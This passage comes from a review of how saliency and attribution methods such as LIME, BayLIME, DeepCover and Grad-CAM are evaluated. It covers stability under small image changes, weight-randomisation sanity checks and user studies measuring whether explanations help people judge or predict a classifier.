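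This result follows almost directly from the formula. If the prior supplies a share s of the posterior mean, a change in LIME's estimate has only 1 − s times its usual effect, so a share of one half halves the measure. The median also leaves out the worst pairs. Zhao and colleagues chose it partly because the maximum was too hard to compute.

It is debatable whether an explanation should be insensitive to the width, because the width helps define importance. Insensitivity is desirable mainly because nobody knows which width to choose.

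For DeepCover, the most important setting is the number of mutants. When Sun and colleagues cut it from 2,000 to 200, the explanation grew by 3% of the picture's pixels, or about 1,500 pixels on a picture of 224 by 224. That increase is modest for an explanation that covers half the picture but large for one that covers 5%.

Size is an incomplete measure of sensitivity, because two explanations of the same size can cover different parts of the image. A better test would compare the overlap between the 2,000-mutant and 200-mutant explanations with the overlap between explanations from two separate 2,000-mutant runs. The second overlap is needed to separate the effect of the smaller sample from DeepCover's ordinary variation between runs.

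### Changing the picture slightly

A change to an image too small for a person to notice can alter the explanation even when the predicted label stays the same. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures of this problem that work with any attribution method because they need only its inputs and outputs. Both compare the attribution maps of the original and altered images by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the maps rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. Maps with a correlation below 0.4 count as inconsistent, and those above 0.6 count as consistent.

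One measure of stability is how much the map changes in the worst case. A genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 slightly altered copies of a picture, keeps mainly those that change the map most without changing the label, combines and alters them at random, and repeats this for 500 rounds. This finds far larger changes than random sampling. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the mean squared difference between maps reached 3.2, compared with 0.013 for the same number of random samples.

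The other measure is the probability that a small random change produces an inconsistent map. Such failures can be too rare for ordinary sampling, so Huang and colleagues estimate their probability in stages. They estimate how often a random change lowers the correlation a little, then how often a further change from there lowers it more, and so on, and multiply these probabilities. For example, five stages with a probability of 1/10 each give 1/100,000.

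The table shows this probability for LIME when the label stays the same, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Mutants per explanation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 2.8% | 31% |
| 200 | 69% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 73% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

In the worst case, the correlation was below 0.001 in all nine settings, so LIME's map could become unrecognisable. Huang and colleagues conclude that more mutants do not significantly improve robustness. This holds for the worst case and for MNIST, but on CelebA the probability fell to about an eightieth of its original value with more mutants.

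LIME's map changes from run to run even when the picture is unaltered, which may explain some of these failures but is unlikely to be their main cause, at least with 200 mutants. LIME normally divides each altered copy into superpixels afresh. When Huang and colleagues kept the original superpixels instead, the probability fell from 69% to about 10⁻¹⁵ on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 and CelebA it fell from about 2% to below 10⁻⁴³, the smallest value the procedure reports. LIME's random draws would have caused failures with fixed superpixels too, so the main cause must be that tiny changes to the pixels move the superpixels' boundaries.

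Huang and colleagues attribute a lack of robustness to the network's geometry and not to the explanation method. Their own result contradicts this for LIME, because keeping the superpixels fixed removed nearly all the failures without changing the network. Anyone comparing LIME's explanations of two nearly identical pictures should therefore use the same superpixels for both.

The worst case and the probability can give opposite impressions. With fixed superpixels on CIFAR-10, the genetic algorithm found altered pictures with a correlation of 0.0004, although random changes would almost never produce one. The worst case matters if someone may tamper with the picture. The probability is closer to what a user would see with camera noise, though the test used uniform random noise, which only roughly imitates it.

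*SAFARI* also counts it as a failure if the label changes but the map stays the same. This is less clearly a fault. If a tiny change to the image switches the label from one breed of dog to another, the evidence for both labels may well be the dog's face.

On 20 ImageNet pictures, the probability of an inconsistent map with an unchanged label was about 1.3% for extremal perturbations and about 10⁻⁴³ for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably helps, since a map with few details has little that can change. Huang and colleagues did not test DeepCover, ReX or BayLIME, and the test is slow for any method that masks the picture. On CelebA, 1,000 LIME explanations took 740 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so 500 rounds of the genetic algorithm would take more than four days for one picture, compared with less than a minute for Grad-CAM.

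Training the network on deliberately altered pictures raised the worst-case correlation on CelebA from 0.08 to 0.55, but lowered accuracy on new pictures from 92% to 79%. The training produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network's trained weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed a test of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* after noticing that some popular maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

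The main version of the test replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, until no trained weights remain. After each step, it compares the new map with the original. Another version randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights in the rest. A third trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, which the network can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

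Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation, which works like the plain gradient but discards negative values at every layer on the backward pass, failed because its maps did not change even after every layer had been randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

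The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison between maps included plus and minus signs. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and the rank correlation stayed high without the signs. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel values, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still shows its outlines, which a viewer could easily mistake for an explanation.

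### Critiques and revised versions

A map of pure noise also passes. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SSIM, a common measure of the similarity between pictures. One factor in SSIM depends on how far two maps vary together, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. A noisy method can therefore score better than a clean one without depending more on the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights also make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients.

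Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. In VGG-16, they randomised only the layers above layer 12. The lake, skin and grass in their photographs remained unimportant, because the lower layers responded little to such even surfaces and later layers cannot use information that never reaches them. A faithful explanation should also hardly change if the output hardly changes. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past a randomised layer, so the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original ones.

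These arguments weaken the case for using the randomisation test to rank methods. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation identified the influential regions better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did, although it does worse on that test. But Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good method should be sensitive to the weights, and their point about lower layers cannot justify a map that stays the same after every layer is randomised.

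The choice of task may also explain why some methods give similar explanations for trained and random networks. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, both networks may respond mostly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses pictures with two objects, a digit and a shape. One network learns to recognise the digit and another the shape, so a faithful method should mark a different object for each network. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed this test. It is more demanding than the original in one respect, since noise cannot pass it.

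Hedström and colleagues proposed two further repairs in 2023. One averages the maps from several noisy copies of the picture before making the comparison, which reduces the advantage of methods that produce noisy maps. The other randomises all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no measure of similarity.

Many papers still use the original test to support their own maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of its network and found a low correlation between the maps before and after. It takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. The low correlation shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and maps of random noise would also have a low correlation. For the same reason, the weight randomisation in Ali and colleagues' 2026 study of tree bark cannot establish that their network relies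 on the bark instead of the background.

### Random weights and methods that mask

Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient methods. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a small network trained on synthetic pictures, and all the methods it compared passed. Black-box methods have an obvious advantage in this test because they get their information from the classifier's outputs. When the outputs change, the map should change too, unless something else determines it.

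A BayLIME map can depend on the prior instead of the trained weights. With the misleading prior from an earlier section, BayLIME gave the irrelevant pixel d of the four-pixel classifier 0.625 and the other pixels no more than 0.125. If a randomised network returns the same score for every mutant, BayLIME gives 0 to a, b and c, and still gives 0.625 to d. The correlation between the two maps is 0.99, so the explanation clearly fails the test. With 100 copies of each mask, the correlation drops to −0.63. Randomisation can therefore expose a prior that outweighs the evidence from the mutants, which repeated runs cannot do. A correct prior that outweighed the evidence would also fail, because the test detects only how much the prior dominates. If the prior comes from Grad-CAM, the user should keep the original Grad-CAM map fixed in this test, since a map computed from the random network would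 change with the network.

Testing DeepCover and ReX by randomising the network's weights is difficult because the random network usually gives the picture a different label. The new map then explains that label instead, and would change for that reason alone. A random network may also give the same label to every picture, including a blank one, in which case DeepCover's generator cannot produce useful mutants.

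Sun and colleagues ran DeepCover on a CIFAR-10 network at several stages of training, rather than randomising its weights, and showed some of the explanations. As training went on, the explanations concentrated more on the meaningful parts of the pictures, such as a cat, but for an aeroplane they moved away from the intuitive parts after the tenth iteration. Sun and colleagues state that this satisfies Adebayo and colleagues' requirement, because the explanations change when the weights do.

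This evidence rules out the possibility that the map ignores the network, as an edge detector would. It is otherwise weaker than the full test because the pictures are a selection and have no similarity scores. DeepCover's explanations also vary somewhat when the network is unchanged. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment several times to reduce this effect, but they do not report its size. An explanation that moves towards the cat is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. The aeroplane example is better evidence because a method that simply looked for objects would have stayed on the aeroplane.

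The test with two objects would suit DeepCover, ReX and BayLIME better than a test with random weights. Both networks are accurate, so each gives a sensible label to explain, and the experimenter can predict where a faithful explanation should move. Running each tool several times on both networks would show whether its explanations differ more between networks than between runs on the same network.

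### Stable maps that explain nothing

A method that always ranked the superpixels from left to right would have a W of 1 without ever running the classifier. Its ranking would also stay the same whatever the kernel width and, if the superpixels were fixed, after any small change to the picture. LIME can also reach a W of 1 if the user fixes its random seed, because every run then uses the same mutants. This consistency can be misleading, as in Blake and colleagues' RISE maps, where using the same masks for every brain scan made the tool repeat the same mistake.

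The stronger the prior, the more it has the same effect. The variance formula above does not contain the prior mean, so a wrong prior stabilises a coefficient exactly as much as a correct one with the same λ. Zhao and colleagues' results on agreement and kernel width therefore show that the prior influences the explanation, but only their insertion, deletion and trigger tests are evidence on whether it makes the explanation more accurate.

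An explanation can pass both the stability tests and the randomisation test without being faithful. For example, a program could turn the network's weights into a single number and use it as the seed for a random heat map. The map would be the same in every run and for every picture, and it would change completely when the weights changed. It would pass every stability test and the original randomisation test, but it would contain no information about which pixels matter. It would fail a masking test or the test with two objects, because both compare the map with the classifier's behaviour.

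## Studies with people who use the explanations

People use explanations to decide whether to accept a label, to predict how the classifier will label other pictures, or to find its faults. Counting how often they succeed at these tasks with and without an explanation is a stricter test than asking their opinion. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings measure plausibility, as do those in Knab and colleagues' study of segmentations.

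Two other recent studies gave participants tasks with right answers. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name the object in a picture that showed only the pixels a method had ranked highest. Each participant saw five pictures from each of four methods. All methods revealed an area of the same size, so none could gain by showing more. That size was taken from MorphoSHAP's own region, which may suit the other methods less well. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw maps of photographs with at least two objects and had to identify which object each map was for.

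Both tasks favour maps that show a recognisable object, whether or not the classifier relied on it. The scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found would score badly on these tasks, even though networks classify them confidently. Several older and larger studies used tasks that depend more on what the classifier does.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether attribution maps help people catch a classifier's mistakes. Each of 320 lay participants saw 30 pictures with the label and confidence score from the network ResNet-34, and decided whether each label was right. About half worked on ImageNet pictures and the rest on Stanford Dogs, a collection of pictures of 120 dog breeds.

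One group saw no explanation. The other groups saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label, or an object map. The object map came from a separate network that finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. That group's results show how much people gain just from having their attention drawn to the object.

The table gives the percentage of labels that participants accepted on unaltered photographs, half of which had wrong labels.

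| Explanation | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 39 | 75 | 58 |
| Grad-CAM | 89 | 41 | 78 | 61 |
| Extremal perturbations | 87 | 40 | 79 | 68 |
| Object map | 84 | 40 | 71 | 54 |
| Similar pictures | 89 | 37 | 80 | 67 |

A helpful explanation should make people accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones. On ImageNet, only showing people similar pictures did both. On dog images, extremal perturbations raised acceptance of correct labels by 4 percentage points and of wrong labels by 9, so people accepted more labels without getting better at telling which were correct.

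The study also included pictures that the researchers had altered slightly to deceive the network. Across all ImageNet pictures, participants were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbations and 72.1% with the object map. The differences between the three maps were not significant. With similar pictures, participants were right 76.1% of the time. On dogs, accuracy fell significantly, from 61.7% to 56.7% with extremal perturbations and to 57.2% with similar pictures.

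These results depend on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the original datasets, where most labels are right. After reweighting, participants who were shown similar pictures as an explanation were the most accurate on dogs, at 82.9%. They accepted 97% of the right labels that the network had given with high confidence, compared with 87% for participants without an explanation. Such cases make up 71% of the dog photographs. An explanation that makes people more trusting can therefore make them more accurate with a reliable classifier and less accurate with an unreliable one.

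On ImageNet, the reweighted accuracy was 84.8% without an explanation and up to 88.8% with a heat map. A rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 scored 80.8%. The object map also beat this rule by at least about 6 points, so a heat map may provide much of its benefit without any information about the classifier.

A follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers gave a similar result. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

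### Choosing between four labels

Some people may tend to say yes in a yes-or-no task, so Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, also showed participants four maps of the same picture, each for a different label, and asked which label was correct. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the maps. In another question, they asked which label the classifier had chosen. The full project had 950 participants, 50 for each combination of task and method, and tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations.

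The table gives the percentage of right answers for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 25%.

| Question | Birds, classifier right | Birds, classifier wrong | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which label is correct? | 71 | 26 | 51 | 30 |
| Which label did the classifier choose? | 69 | 54 | 48 | 36 |

When the classifier misidentified a bird, participants identified the label it had chosen in 54% of answers, but the correct label in only 26%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not yet reliable enough to help people make decisions. This is a fair conclusion about usefulness, but it does not show that the maps are unfaithful. When the classifier is wrong, a faithful map shows the evidence that led to the mistake, and that evidence may look convincing.

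Kim and colleagues also ran a yes-or-no task, in which participants who saw a Grad-CAM map accepted 72% of the correct bird labels and 67% of the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. However, the task had no group without explanations. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people accepted 58% of the wrong dog labels without a map and 61% with Grad-CAM, so most of this trust probably does not come from the map.

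*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. This criticism applies less to the task of choosing between four labels, because that task has a right answer.

Participants valued explanations more than their results justified. They would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding lower after they saw their scores.

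### Predicting the classifier's behaviour

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn from explanations how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new ones. They saw explanation maps only while studying. If the maps had also appeared in the test, a map that merely encoded the label would have given away the answer.

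In three separate experiments, each participant saw one of six kinds of attribution map, no map, or a control map that marked conspicuous areas without using the classifier. Each group had about 30 people. In the first experiment, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background. The second used two plant families whose leaves are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which ResNet50 often confuses. In the husky and fox experiments, half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so participants could not reliably predict its label just by identifying the animal.

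The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests. Occlusion, the only masking method in the study, covers one patch of the picture at a time.

| Map during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Control | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |

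Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map for leaves. No method helped with foxes.

The husky experiment is the best evidence here that attribution maps can give people accurate information about a classifier. The control map did not help, so Grad-CAM's gain of 20 points must come from information about this classifier. That information may have been coarse, however, because participants only had to notice that the background mattered.

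Colin and colleagues also infer from the results with the control map that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The leaf experiment does not support this, since the group shown the control map did slightly better than the group shown no map.

They suggest that maps failed for foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that a classifier relies on the ears does not help someone who cannot tell whether the ears' shape, width or colour matters. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the study used only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the tasks could also be responsible.

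### Finding a faulty classifier

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to judge a classifier as a whole, as someone deciding whether to release it would. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's labels and maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. One classifier was sound and the others had deliberate faults, such as mislabelled training pictures, a randomised top layer or a reliance on the background.

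The median ratings for the properly trained classifier were 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods. The classifier trained on mislabelled pictures got 1, 2 and 1, but participants said they had rejected it mainly because of its labels. The classifier that relied on the background got 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

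The maps therefore seem to have raised doubts about the background without convincing everyone. No group judged the classifiers from the labels alone, so the size of this effect is unknown. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people might rely less on the labels if they know less about the subject than most people know about dogs.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in training data and checked that networks trained on it relied on them. The explanation methods were ineffective at revealing a cue the user did not already know about, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also make a network appear to rely on a cue when it did not.

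*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different methods do so. The two positions are partly compatible, because a statistical comparison can detect a signal in a map that a person looking at the map would miss.

### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

Nguyen and colleagues compared participants' accuracy with three scores of how well a map overlaps a box people had drawn around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the correlations for the other combinations of method and dataset lay between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between such scores and participants' confidence in a prediction.

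Nguyen and colleagues' test was unlikely to find a strong relation because only about two people judged each picture with a given method, which made the accuracy estimate for each picture very imprecise. They also used only correctly labelled pictures, so the correlations show whether a well-placed map encourages people to accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them reject a wrong one.

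Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion score. Methods with better scores were not more useful, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. They warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness could make explanations less useful.

This warning goes further than the evidence. The comparison covers only six methods, and the masking tests showed that a good deletion score does not establish that a map is faithful. The comparison is a good reason not to use deletion scores to predict whether a map will help people, but it does not show that faithfulness itself makes an explanation less useful.

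### Useful explanations and faithful ones

Success in a user study does not prove that an explanation is faithful. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, similar pictures helped people most on ImageNet, although they did not identify any pixels that the network had used. A map can also help by pointing to an object the user had overlooked, even if the classifier relied on something else. If a classifier recognises horses by a source tag, a map that marks the horse will help users confirm the label but hide the fault.

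Another problem with user ratings is that people tend to approve of a map that agrees with their own reasoning, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as confirmation bias.

A faithful explanation does not always help its user. BagNet, one of the networks in HIVE, computes a map for each class, adds up the values in each map and outputs the class with the highest total, so the maps fully determine its label. Participants only had to pick the most strongly coloured of four maps to identify that label, but the maps looked too similar. On birds, participants succeeded just 50% of the time when BagNet was right and 30% when it was wrong.

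Colin and colleagues give a more extreme example. A complete list of a network's weights is an entirely faithful explanation and contains everything needed to predict the network's labels, but nobody could use it.

### Redundancy and the size of an explanation

None of these experiments tested DeepCover, ReX or BayLIME. Sun and colleagues chose not to use human judges to evaluate DeepCover, noting that such evaluations are widely accepted but often subjective. Tasks with correct answers would largely avoid this subjectivity, because they measure how well people perform rather than which explanations they prefer.

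Sun and colleagues defend DeepCover by citing a preference for redundancy that was found in research on written answers to everyday questions, not on pictures. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* gives the example of why China's population was not decreasing after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third combined the two, and participants generally preferred such combined answers.

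The combined answer gives additional reasons, whereas a redundant DeepCover explanation contains unnecessary pixels. A list of several sufficient sets for a picture, such as MULTEX produces, is closer to the combined answer. The research also measured how good people thought the answers were, not what they could do with them. Earlier studies with simpler, artificial scenarios had found that people preferred simple explanations.

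The difference between extra reasons and extra pixels matters for predicting a classifier's output. For example, the four-pixel classifier needs pixel a and at least one of pixels b and c. Suppose users assume every pixel in an explanation is necessary unless they see alternative sets.

| Explanation shown | Masks for which the user predicts the output correctly |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | 14 of 16 |
| {a, b, c} | 12 of 16 |
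| {a, b} or {a, c} | 16 of 16 |

Adding c to the first set makes the user's predictions worse, but showing {a, c} as a separate alternative makes them perfect. Both changes add the same pixel, so the total area shown is the same in both cases and can't be used to tell which change helps.

An explanation that covers a small area can still be hard to understand. Colin and colleagues measured the complexity of each map by how well its image file could be compressed, and in one experiment the least complex maps were the most useful. By this measure, scattered pixels are more complex than a compact region with the same number of pixels. Their procedure could also test sufficient sets directly. One group of people would be trained on a single set per picture and another on several, and the two groups would then be compared on how well they predict the classifier's labels for new pictures.
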